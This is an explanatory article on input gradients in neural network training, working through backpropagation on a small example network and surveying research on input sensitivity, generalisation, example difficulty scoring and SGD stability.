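# Input gradients in neural network training: what they measure and what they are used for

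## Why training normally discards the input gradient

An input gradient is the derivative of a neural network's training loss, or of one of its output scores, with respect to the network's input. It has one entry per input coordinate, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives 3,072 entries. Each entry is the rate at which the loss or score would change if that coordinate rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Researchers use input gradients to make saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its supposed importance to the output, and adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Ordinary training uses only the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights, although the algorithm that computes it stops just one multiplication short of the input gradient.

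Students in Andrew Ng's deep learning course program backpropagation themselves, and their code computes a value it never uses, dA0, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the training inputs. On the course's forum, one learner asked *Can we use dA0 to do something cool?* and suggested making adversarial examples or choosing the next training example. Another, in *Week4 - Building Blocks of Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether this leftover error could be sent forward through the network again. The usual answer, given in *Why is there no A0 or X in the backward chain?*, is that the inputs are training data, which nobody can modify, so the code discards the gradient. This correctly explains why the course ignores dA0, but it doesn't settle whether dA0 could help choose better weights, which takes a little arithmetic to work out.

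### Weights, layers and loss

A neural network turns a list of numbers, the input, into one or more output numbers by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and usually adds a constant (a bias) to each result. Most layers then apply a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each result separately. One common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

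Training needs examples whose right answer, called the label or target, is already known. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the target. The weight gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Together these rates give the direction of steepest increase, so a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Training repeats such steps many times. Backpropagation computes the weight gradient efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, from the loss back towards the input.

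### A small network, forward and backward

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units with ReLU, one output and no biases. Its first-layer weight matrix W₁ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 0.5), and its output weights are (1, 2). The input is x = (1, 2), the target is 3, and the loss L is half the squared error. The forward pass goes:

- first layer before ReLU: (1·1 − 1·2, 1·1 + 0.5·2) = (−1, 2)
- after ReLU: (0, 2)
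- output: 1·0 + 2·2 = 4
- loss: ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5

The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is 4 − 3 = 1. Each output weight multiplies one hidden value, so the gradient for the output weights is 1 times the hidden values, or (0, 2). Likewise, the derivative with respect to the hidden values is 1 times the output weights, or (1, 2). ReLU changed the first hidden unit's value from −1 to 0, and a tiny change in the −1 would still give 0, so the first derivative becomes 0. The result is the error signal δ = (0, 2), the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's values before ReLU.

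The first-layer weight gradient and the input gradient are both computed from the error signals in δ. Multiplying each error signal by each input coordinate gives the weight gradient, a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 4). Multiplying each error signal by the row of weights feeding its unit, then adding the resulting rows, gives the input gradient: 0·(1, −1) + 2·(1, 0.5) = (2, 1). A direct check confirms the second entry. When the second input coordinate rises from 2 to 2.01, the output becomes 4.01 and the loss rises to 0.51005, an increase of almost exactly 0.01 times 1.

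Following either gradient downhill lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.01 times the weight gradient from the weights in both layers changes the second row of W₁ to (0.98, 0.46) and the second output weight to 1.98. The output falls to about 3.76 and the loss to 0.29. Subtracting 0.01 times the input gradient from the input instead, with the weights fixed, changes the input to (0.98, 1.99) and lowers the loss to about 0.45. But the network hasn't changed, so it still outputs 4 for (1, 2). The second step only made the example easier, which doesn't help someone who wants a network that handles the original example. This is why the forum reply says that the inputs can't be modified. Anyone can change the numbers, but they would then no longer record what somebody measured.

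### What the software leaves out

In every layer above the first, multiplying the error signal by the weights gives the derivative that the layer below needs to compute its own weight gradients. At the first layer, training has no use for this product because there are no weights below. A reply in *W4 _L_model_backward_Why do we need dA0* explains that each step in the course's code returns derivatives for the layer's weights, its biases and the previous layer's values. The same step runs for every layer, so the code computes the input gradient, dA0, whether or not it is needed.

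PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training networks, normally doesn't compute the input gradient at all. The sample code for a linear layer in PyTorch's *Extending PyTorch* (2017, last updated August 2026) computes the input's gradient on one line and the weights' gradient on another. Each line runs only if a flag called `needs_input_grad` is set for that gradient. The name is slightly confusing because "input" here means anything that goes into the operation, including the weights. The maintainers note that these checks are optional and there "only to improve efficiency".

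The setting behind the flag is `requires_grad`, which is off by default for an ordinary array of data. PyTorch's *Understanding requires_grad, retain_grad, Leaf, and Non-leaf Tensors*, a tutorial by Justin Silver, gives an example with three inputs, two outputs, every number set to 1, a ReLU and a squared-error loss. After the backward pass, every entry of the weight gradient is 3, and PyTorch stores no gradient for the input. With the setting on, the gradient would be 6 for each of the three inputs. PyTorch does compute gradients for the hidden values, because the chain rule needs them, but by default it doesn't keep them afterwards.

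In *Ctx.needs_input_grad behaviour*, Andrei built a network with a 3-to-64 layer followed by a 64-to-64 layer, and printed each layer's `needs_input_grad` flags for input, weights and bias during the backward pass. The second layer had all three flags on, while in the first only the input flag was off.

With his batch of 100 examples, the skipped product would have taken 100 × 64 × 3 = 19,200 multiplications, only 1.5% of the roughly 1.27 million in all the other matrix products of the forward and backward passes. The share grows when the first layer makes up more of the network. In a single linear layer, the forward product, the weight gradient and the input gradient each take the same number of multiplications, so skipping the input gradient saves a third of them. PyTorch also avoids storing an array as large as the batch of inputs. In deep networks, where skipping the input gradient saves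 little computation, the main reason to leave it out is that nobody would use it.

JAX, another framework, has no such switch on the data. Its `jax.grad` differentiates a function with respect to one of its arguments, by default the first, according to the JAX reference entry. The example loss in JAX's *Automatic differentiation* takes the weights as its first argument and treats the data as constants, so the default gives a weight gradient. If the loss took the input as its first argument instead, the same call would give the input gradient.

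Getting the input gradient in PyTorch takes one changed setting, and the harder part may be specifying which gradient is wanted. In *Gradient in the input*, a user asked for the gradients "in the input layer", and the reply had to distinguish the gradient of the first layer's weights, which PyTorch stores by default, from the gradient of the input, which needs `requires_grad=True`. In one common case, training does need the gradient at the first layer's input. A language model looks up a learned list of numbers (an embedding) for each piece of text, and training uses that gradient to adjust the lists.

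### What the weight gradient already contains

Skipping the product would be a poor economy if the input gradient held something that the weight update could use. Write G for the first-layer weight gradient and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With xᵀ for the input laid out as a row and W₁ᵀ for the weight matrix with its rows turned into columns, the two products of the backward pass are

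G = δxᵀ and g = W₁ᵀδ.

Multiply the first on the left by W₁ᵀ, and the second appears inside it:

W₁ᵀG = W₁ᵀδxᵀ = gxᵀ.

In the small network, W₁ᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5), and the weight gradient G has rows (0, 0) and (2, 4). Their product W₁ᵀG has rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). Multiplying the input gradient g = (2, 1), written as a column, by the input x = (1, 2), written as a row, gives the same matrix. Multiplying that matrix by x gives (10, 5), and dividing by the squared length of x, which is 5, gives g. So for a single example whose input isn't all zeros, anyone who has the weights, the input and the weight gradient can recover the input gradient afterwards.

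The error signal δ can't always be recovered from the input gradient. In the small network W₁ is invertible, so the input gradient (2, 1) determines δ. In Andrei's first layer, the input gradient has only 3 numbers, computed from 64 error signals, so many different sets of error signals give the same gradient. Some give an input gradient of zero even though the weights still receive an update. This counts against a suggestion in the first forum thread that the size of each example's dA0 might identify the most influential training examples (the person who made it said he was only free-associating). How much one example changes the first-layer weights depends on the length of δ times the length of x, which is a different quantity from the length of g.

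For a batch of examples, the identity holds only as an average. The framework adds up the examples' weight gradients, and the sum generally does not determine the individual input gradients. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) applies the averaged identity to any layer that works by matrix multiplication, with that layer's input in place of x. It combines the identity with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to derive a formula that a network's weights must satisfy once training has converged. The derivation is algebraic and needs no experiment to support it.

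The input gradient therefore adds nothing to a steepest-descent step on the same loss. That step follows the negative of the weight gradient by definition, and g is a combination of δ and W₁, both already available in the backward pass. A more sophisticated optimiser could use g in some other kind of step, but g would still provide no new information about the loss.

### Loss gradients and score gradients

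The previous calculations started the backward pass at the loss, which depends on the target, and produced a loss gradient. The backward pass can also start at the output, which produces a score gradient, the derivative of one output score with respect to the input. In the small network both gradients are (2, 1), but only because the output exceeds the target by exactly 1. If the target were 5, the loss gradient would be (−2, −1), and if it were 4, the loss gradient would be zero. The score gradient would still be (2, 1) because it doesn't depend on the target, so it can also be computed for unlabelled inputs.

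A classifier outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each logit has its own score gradient, and these gradients form the rows of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input coordinate. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The loss gradient is then a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, where each row's weight is the predicted probability of its class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class.

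Suppose a classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.999. That class's row then has a weight of −0.001, and the weights of the other rows add up to 0.001, so the loss gradient will usually be tiny even if the individual scores change steeply with the input. Someone who looked only at the loss gradient could conclude that the classifier hardly responds to its input here, even though the score gradients might be large.

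One backward pass computes one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, which is all a loss gradient requires. Computing the whole Jacobian takes more work. In *Compute the gradients of all logins with respect to input* (the title means logits), a PyTorch user with ten classes described looping over them one at a time and asked for a faster method. The first suggestion was a single pass with a weight of 1 on every class, which adds the ten gradients together. The user pointed out that the result had the wrong shape. For five colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, it holds 15,360 numbers, while the separate gradients hold 153,600. PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) lists a function that computes the full Jacobian.

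### When the objective changes

The argument that the input gradient is redundant applies to a fixed loss, but not to an objective that includes the input gradient itself. For example, to make the output change little when the input does, one can add half the squared length of the score gradient to the training objective. In the small network, only the second hidden unit is on, so the score gradient is the second output weight times the second row of W₁, 2·(1, 0.5) = (2, 1), and the added term is ½(2² + 1²) = 2.5.

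That term depends on the weights, so it has its own weight gradient. For the second row of W₁, this gradient is (4, 2), whereas the original loss's gradient is (2, 4). These point in different directions, so a step that accounts for both differs from the one ordinary training would take. To compute (4, 2), software has to differentiate an expression that already contains a derivative. This is called double backpropagation, and it takes extra computation.

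Training on altered inputs also changes the objective. Moving each input along its own gradient before training on it means the loss is computed at different points, which produces different error signals and a different weight gradient. The input gradient is used before the weight update begins, and it helps determine what the weights should fit. Experiments are needed to find out whether the resulting network is better than one from ordinary training, because the algebra doesn't settle this.

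## What the size of the input gradient says about sensitivity

Whether the input gradient belongs in a training objective depends partly on what its size means. Each entry is a rate of change, so we can use the gradient to predict how much the loss or a score will change when the input changes slightly. The prediction depends on the direction of the input change, and random changes call for a different summary of the gradient than deliberately damaging ones.

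### Random changes and worst-case changes

The prediction comes from the first-order Taylor expansion. For a small change Δ to an input with d coordinates,

L(x + Δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + g_dΔ_d,

where g is the loss gradient. In the small network the loss gradient at (1, 2) is (2, 1), so moving the input to (1.01, 1.98) should have no effect, because 2·0.01 − 1·0.02 = 0, and the output does stay at exactly 4.

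Suppose the change is random noise, independent in each coordinate, with mean zero and variance σ². The same expansion applies to each output of a network, so output i changes by about Jᵢ₁Δ₁ + … + JᵢdΔ_d, where J is the Jacobian. Squaring this sum produces cross terms such as 2Jᵢ₁Jᵢ₂Δ₁Δ₂, which average to zero because the noise in different coordinates is independent. The remaining terms each contain a Δⱼ², which averages σ². Adding up over the outputs gives

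expected squared change in the output ≈ σ²‖J‖²_F.

Here ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With a single output, it is the length (L2 norm) of the score gradient. The small network's gradient is (2, 1), which has length √5, or about 2.24, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically changes its output by about 0.022.

Now suppose someone may move each coordinate by up to ε and wants to raise the loss as much as possible. The best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε, upwards where its gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. Coordinate j then adds ε|gⱼ|, so

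largest increase in the loss ≈ ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, which is 3 for the gradient (2, 1). With ε = 0.01, the predicted rise in the loss is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. The input becomes (1.01, 2.01) and the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.53045, which is close to the prediction.

With two coordinates, the L1 and L2 norms are close, at 3 and 2.24. But if all d entries of the gradient have the same size a, the L1 norm is ad and the L2 norm is a√d, so the L1 norm is √d times larger. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, that is about 55 times. This is one reason a network that barely reacts to noise can still be easy to fool.

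### Where the prediction breaks down

The gradient describes the network's behavior only very close to one input. In the small network, the first hidden unit switches on once the first coordinate exceeds the second, and the score gradient jumps from (2, 1) to (3, 0). Extrapolating from the gradient at (1, 2), we would expect an output of 8 after raising the first coordinate to 3, but the actual output is 9. At (−1, 1) both hidden units are off, so the output and both components of the score gradient are 0. Yet raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the output to 1. A zero gradient in such a flat (saturated) region doesn't mean the coordinate is irrelevant, which is also a problem for saliency maps.

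The worst-case formula is also inaccurate because it leaves out the curvature of the loss. With ε = 1 instead of 0.01, it predicts that the loss will rise by 3, but the loss rises by 7.5 because squared error grows faster than linearly. Where the output exactly matches the target, the formula predicts no rise, although any change to the output would raise the loss.

*Neural Expansion* (2026), a preprint from Florida State University, tested how far the linear approximation holds in a trained network. It splits the Jacobian of the last hidden layer into perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the layer responds to movement in that direction. For a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the approximation held about three times as far along the least sensitive directions as along the most sensitive ones. It therefore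 held over the shortest distance in the directions that matter most for worst-case changes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, only 10 to 15 of the singular values were clearly above zero. Since the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, those few directions accounted for nearly all of the layer's average-case sensitivity.

The norms also depend on the input's units. If the second input of the small network were a length in metres, switching to centimetres and dividing the corresponding weights by 100 would not change the network's outputs. But the score gradient would become (2, 0.01), and its L1 norm would fall from 3 to 2.01. Gradient norms are only comparable across networks if the inputs have the same scale.

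A Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs, so it doesn't depend on the choice of a single input. In the small network, the score gradient is (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 1) or (3, 0), depending on which hidden units are on. K is the largest of the four gradients' lengths, which is 3, compared with a local value of 2.24 at (1, 2).

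A large network has too many cases to list, so a common shortcut is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change. In the small network these factors are 1.5 and √5, which gives an upper bound of 3.35. The overestimate can compound with every extra layer, and *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) notes that only loose upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are available for neural networks, whereas software can compute the average squared Jacobian norm over a dataset exactly. A Lipschitz bound limits sensitivity at every input, which an average cannot do, but the inputs that determine the bound may be very different from those the network receives in use.

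### Sensitivity and test accuracy

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) conducted a large study of average-case sensitivity, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They investigated why large networks often do better on new data than small ones, despite having ample capacity to memorise their training data. They measured sensitivity without labels, using the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities (after the softmax), averaged over test inputs.

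The experiments used four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The largest experiment trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings, including widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, five activation functions and five optimisers. Most comparisons kept only networks with 100% training accuracy, or at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. The plots from this experiment cover 2,160 networks on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 on CIFAR-100. With training accuracy fixed at 100%, the gap between training and test accuracy equals the test error, so poorly trained networks can't distort the comparison. However, these results don't cover networks that don't fully fit their training data.

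On all four datasets, networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalization gap. Novak and colleagues show this in scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to compare with later work. They also counted how often hidden units switched on or off along a path between shifted copies of an image. That count didn't rank networks of different sizes correctly, because larger networks have more units to switch.

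One study compared behaviour near and away from the training data by training a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measuring the Jacobian norm along ellipses through input space. On an ellipse that passed through three training digits, the norm dropped sharply near each digit, while on random ellipses far from any data it stayed level. Some of that drop could come from the softmax alone, because the probabilities hardly change where a network is very confident, and a network that fits its training data perfectly is usually confident there. But the softmax can't explain why hidden units also switched on or off less often near the digits.

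Other experiments compared pairs of networks that, with one exception, differed in a single respect. The Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap were both larger when networks were trained on random labels instead of correct ones, without data augmentation (shifted and flipped copies of the images), or on the full dataset at every step instead of small batches. The exception is the full-batch comparison, where the full-batch networks also used a different optimiser, L-BFGS, so the result can't be attributed to batch size alone.

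### Warning signs for single inputs

Sensitivity is only a partial guide to which individual inputs a network gets wrong, even if it predicts the network's overall error. Novak and colleagues plotted the Jacobian norm against the loss for single test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

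This is because, if the network gives the correct class a probability of p, the gradient of that probability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. With two classes, the relation is exact. The table below compares s, the length of the gradient of the difference between the two logits, with the lengths of two other gradients.

| Probability of the correct class | Gradient of the logit difference | Gradient of the probability | Loss gradient |
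|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | s | 0.001s | 0.001s |
| 0.5 | s | 0.25s | 0.5s |
| 0.001 | s | 0.001s | 0.999s |

A confident mistake and a confident correct answer give the same probability gradient. The loss gradient differs between them, but computing it requires the correct label, which isn't known for a new input.

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, use the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and the loss gradient to predict hallucination, where a language model writes fluent text that is wrong or unsupported. For the small network this is 4/(√5·√5) = 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the gradient were twice as long, so it measures alignment, not size. For a language model, the input is the prompt's embeddings with their mean subtracted, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the prompt's own text, so the score can be computed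 before the model writes any of its answer. They hypothesize that a low cosine means the prompt does little to constrain the answer.

The test ran one 7-billion-parameter model, deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5, on 500 undergraduate maths problems, and five other language models judged its answers. The cosine reached an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.79), meaning a randomly chosen hallucinated answer had a riskier score than a randomly chosen clean one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on the margins between the model's logits, which needs no gradient, reached 0.685. The loss on the prompt scored 0.35, which would be 0.65 with its sign reversed.

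The prompt may therefore contain some warning, but this experiment gives little reason to think the input gradient is an especially good way to extract it. Oddly, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for images, with higher cosines on misclassified ones. Their theory accommodates both directions, but the language result comes from a single preprint and needs independent replication on other models and on subjects besides maths, preferably with human judges.

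### Convolutional networks and the scale of the logits

Novak and colleagues left convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, to future work. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, took them up with a measure that needs no backward pass. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each image, averaged the resulting changes over the logits, and took the variance of that average. (This is a slightly strange choice, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities at all.)

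Forouzesh and colleagues' theoretical argument links sensitivity to test loss through the variance between networks trained separately on the same task. Under strong assumptions, including independent random weights, that variance is proportional to the output sensitivity. If the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, the variance should make up most of the test loss. They call the approximation crude, but across several convolutional architectures trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97.

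The correlation was weaker for a group of better-trained networks with test accuracies of up to 87%. The correlation with test loss was 0.648 for output sensitivity, 0.414 for the Jacobian norm of the logits, and only 0.116 for the measure of Novak and colleagues. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, for the reason in the last row of the table. Novak and colleagues had instead reported that the logit Jacobian was the worse predictor, but they didn't show the data.

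At least some of the disagreement probably arises because Novak and colleagues compared sensitivity with accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues compared it with test loss. Tripling all of a network's logits leaves every classification the same, but it triples the logit gradients and greatly increases the loss on confident mistakes. Sensitivity and loss can therefore rise together without any drop in accuracy.

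Forouzesh and colleagues discuss this rescaling, and one of their experiments shows how much it can matter. For four-layer networks trained on part of MNIST, sensitivity had a correlation of 0.958 with test loss but −0.757 with classification error, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. When they rescaled each network's logits to make its confidence more realistic, the correlation with classification error nearly disappeared (0.087). They also found that the sensitivity of untrained networks tracked the test loss after training. Since an untrained network hasn't learned anything, that relation must come from the architecture and the scale of the starting weights.

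### Correlation and cause

Later work mostly supports some link between sensitivity and generalisation. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) measured sensitivity around training points in networks of increasing size. Sensitivity rose until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training data, then fell, and test error followed a similar curve. This is more persuasive than a steady trend would be, because few other quantities would rise and fall at the same sizes. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) still cites Novak and colleagues for the link. *Neural Expansion* reports a correlation of 0.99 between test accuracy and how far one can move from a training digit towards others of its class before the prediction changes. But that correlation is across successive stages of training on MNIST, and almost anything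 that grows during training would correlate with accuracy.

The main dispute is over whether low sensitivity is desirable. Novak and colleagues warned against extending their findings from images to tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may rightly change the answer. An extreme case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer, so a network that computes parity correctly has to be sensitive.

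Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have trouble learning sensitive functions, whose output often changes when one bit or token of the input changes. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, for long inputs, transformers can fit these functions only at weights where a small change raises the loss steeply, and it cautions that a bias towards low sensitivity need not help on real data. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) gives examples where the bias does harm. Transformers trained on noisy inputs, with labels from the clean versions, settled on a function less sensitive than the one they were supposed to learn. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that, even for transformers, this kind of sensitivity has drawbacks as a measure of simplicity. It is also different from a gradient, but the caution against assuming that lower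 sensitivity is better applies to gradients too, since how sensitive a network should be depends on the task.

Even for images, the correlation doesn't establish that lowering the norm would improve test accuracy. In the paired experiments, Novak and colleagues changed the labels, the augmentation, the activation function or the optimiser, and any of these could have affected the norm and the accuracy separately. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a quantity that helps when training penalises it from one that correctly ranks networks after training. The sum of squared weights often works as a penalty but can rank networks wrongly. Doubling the first-layer weights of the small network and halving its output weights raises the sum from 8.25 to 14.25 without changing any output. The score gradient doesn't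 change either, so it avoids this particular flaw.

Cheng and colleagues found that changes of a realistic size to the weights often explained generalisation much better than infinitesimal ones. They didn't test input gradients, but the same might hold for inputs. Forouzesh and colleagues found that actual noise did better than the Jacobian (0.648 against 0.414), although the two measures also differ in how they combine the logits.

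Cheng and colleagues would expect a quantity that ranks networks well across many settings to be promising as a penalty, so the correlation is a reason to try penalizing the norm. Testing whether this works requires training networks with and without the penalty, which neither Novak and colleagues nor Forouzesh and colleagues did.

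## How input gradients change over the course of training

Each weight update changes a network's input gradients, even at a fixed input. In the small network, the earlier training step of 0.01 changes the score gradient at (1, 2) from (2, 1) to about (1.94, 0.91). The loss gradient shrinks more, from (2, 1) to about (1.48, 0.69), because the error also falls. The score gradient is therefore better for tracking a network's sensitivity through training.

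### Scoring images by how much their gradients vary

Variance of Gradients (VoG), which Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) proposed in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, ranks images by how much their score gradients change during training. The idea is that the gradients of easy images settle down while those of hard images keep moving. The calculation goes:

1. Save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.
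2. At each checkpoint, take the gradient of one logit with respect to the image. This can be the logit of the true class or, if there is no label, of the predicted class.
3. Average the gradient over the three colour channels to get one number per pixel.
4. For each pixel, compute the spread of that number across the checkpoints.
5. Average the spread over all pixels.
6. Subtract the mean score of the image's class and divide by the standard deviation of the scores in that class.

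The published formula for the fourth step is

√(1/K) · Σₜ (Sₜ − μ)²,

where K is the number of checkpoints, Sₜ is the pixel's gradient at checkpoint t, and μ is its mean. The square root covers only 1/K, so the result is neither a variance nor a standard deviation. If we treat the small network before and after its training step as two checkpoints, the formula gives an average of 0.0020 over the two inputs. The average variance is 0.0014 and the average standard deviation is 0.037.

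The formula gives √K times the variance, and the factor of √K doesn't affect the ranking if every image has the same number of checkpoints. But using standard deviations instead can change the ranking. Suppose one image has two pixels with standard deviations of 1 and 1, and another has two with 0 and 1.8. The second has the lower average standard deviation (0.9 against 1) but the higher average variance (1.62 against 1). Anyone reimplementing VoG has to choose between the two measures. They also have to choose between raw, class-normalised and absolute class-normalised scores for the last step, since Agarwal and colleagues list all three in the instructions for their code.

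VoG also depends on both how much a gradient fluctuates and how large it is. If one image's gradients are twice as long as another's at every checkpoint, and both fluctuate by the same percentage, the first has twice the standard deviation. Normalising within a class doesn't remove this difference.

### Hard, mislabelled and unfamiliar images

Agarwal and colleagues first tried VoG on two clusters of points in the plane, where points near the boundary between the classes scored highest. They then trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 350 epochs (passes through the training data). They also trained a larger version, ResNet-50, for about 90 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Test accuracy was 89.6% on CIFAR-10, 66.9% on CIFAR-100 and 76.7% on ImageNet.

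When Agarwal and colleagues sorted the test images into tenths by VoG, the error rate rose with the score on all three datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. High-scoring images tended to have cluttered backgrounds or unusual viewpoints. Using only the last three checkpoints gave nearly the same results as using the full set, so the method takes little extra computation if some checkpoints are already saved. They also say that restricting the test to low-scoring images improves generalisation, but this only raises the measured accuracy, because it leaves out hard images and doesn't change the network.

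The relation reversed when they used only the first three epochs, and high-scoring images now had the lower error rates. Their explanation is that easy examples drive the early weight updates and hard ones drive the later updates. This is plausible, although VoG uses the gradient of a logit rather than of the loss, so an example's loss can influence its score only through the weights. On the two CIFAR datasets, the reversal appeared only when they lowered the early learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient in each update) from the 0.1 of their main experiments to 0.001. A high score can therefore indicate either an easy or a hard image, depending on which checkpoints were used to compute it and the learning rate at the time.

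Agarwal and colleagues tested whether VoG picks out memorised examples by randomly shuffling 20% of the training labels and training until the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones.

| Dataset | Mean score, original labels | Mean score, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 (standard deviation 0.54) | 0.85 (0.75) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 (0.46) | 0.82 (0.71) |

Both differences had p-values below 0.001, but with 40,000 images in one group and 10,000 in the other, a difference of only 0.03 on CIFAR-10 would have met that threshold too. The p-values are strong evidence that the group means differ, but very weak evidence about whether any one image has a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, an image with its original label needs to score only 0.43 standard deviations above its group's mean to match the average image with a shuffled label. If the scores were normally distributed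 (they probably aren't), a random image with a shuffled label would outscore a random image with its original label about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% by chance.

VoG did better at detecting images from outside the training distribution. On MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption, its average AUROC was 85.4%, higher than seven of the nine other methods. The two methods that did better, at 89.9% and 95.9%, both require training an extra model. Agarwal and colleagues also compared VoG with the simplest alternative, the network's highest class probability, using three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and five sets of unfamiliar images. VoG had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.6 percentage points, but on random noise its AUROC was 7.6 points lower with two of the three architectures. It also had trouble with ImageNet-O,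 a set of images chosen because classifiers confidently mislabel them. About 30% of these images had scores in the top quarter and 24% had scores in the bottom quarter, while random scores would put 25% in each.

### A bound from the first layer

VoG measures how input gradients differ between images. Other researchers have studied whether ordinary training keeps input gradients small overall, even when the objective has no term for them. They start from two products in the backward pass, the first-layer weight gradient G = δxᵀ and the input gradient g = W₁ᵀδ.

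Every entry of G is one error signal times one input coordinate, so its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is exactly ‖δ‖·‖x‖. The length of g is at most ‖W₁‖·‖δ‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Replacing ‖δ‖ by ‖G‖/‖x‖ gives

‖g‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖G‖ / ‖x‖.

In the small network, ‖W₁‖ is 1.5 and ‖G‖/‖x‖ is √20/√5 = 2, so the bound on the length of g is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The actual length is √5, or about 2.24. The same inequality holds for score gradients, where the backward pass starts at the output instead of the loss.

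If small changes to the weights hardly affect the output, and the first-layer weights aren't too large, small changes to the input can't affect the output much either. But the output can be insensitive to the input while still being sensitive to the weights, because error signals can cancel in the product W₁ᵀδ.

The derivation also treats every entry of W₁ as a separate weight, but convolutional networks share weights. If a single weight w multiplies both coordinates of the input (1, 1), and the error signals are 1 and −1, the two contributions to the gradient of w cancel, but the input gradient is (w, −w). The link between weight gradients and input gradients therefore needs experimental evidence in networks with shared weights.

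### Why larger steps can favour smaller input gradients

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, combined this inequality with an argument about where training can settle. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Near a minimum of the loss, an update that is too large for the curvature overshoots and leaves the parameters further from the minimum than before. Sharp minima are therefore unstable at high learning rates.

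The small network shows how this can affect the input gradient. Suppose the target is 4, which the network already outputs. The loss gradient is then zero, and in the direction where the loss curves most, its curvature equals the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to all the weights, which is 24 (20 from the first layer plus 4 from the output weights). If the weights are slightly off in this direction, an update with learning rate η multiplies their displacement from the minimum by 1 − 24η. This factor is −0.2 when η = 0.05, so the weights return to the minimum over repeated updates, but it is −1.4 when η = 0.1, so they move away.

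Other weights also give an output of 4. Changing the second row of W₁ to (1.2, 0.9) and the second output weight to 4/3 lowers the curvature to 17.9, which is stable at η = 0.1. It also shortens the score gradient from 2.24 to exactly 2. Training with the larger learning rate can't stay at the original solution, though it won't necessarily end at this one.

For many training examples, Ma and Ying assume a single output, squared error and a network that fits every example exactly. They use the sum of the loss's curvatures in all weight directions, which at such a minimum equals the average squared length of the output's weight gradient. (They call this sum flatness, although a larger value means a sharper minimum.) The norm inequality then gives

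average ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² / min‖x‖² × sum of curvatures,

where f is the output and min‖x‖ is the length of the shortest training input. For the small network with target 4, the right-hand side is 10.8 and the left-hand side is 5.

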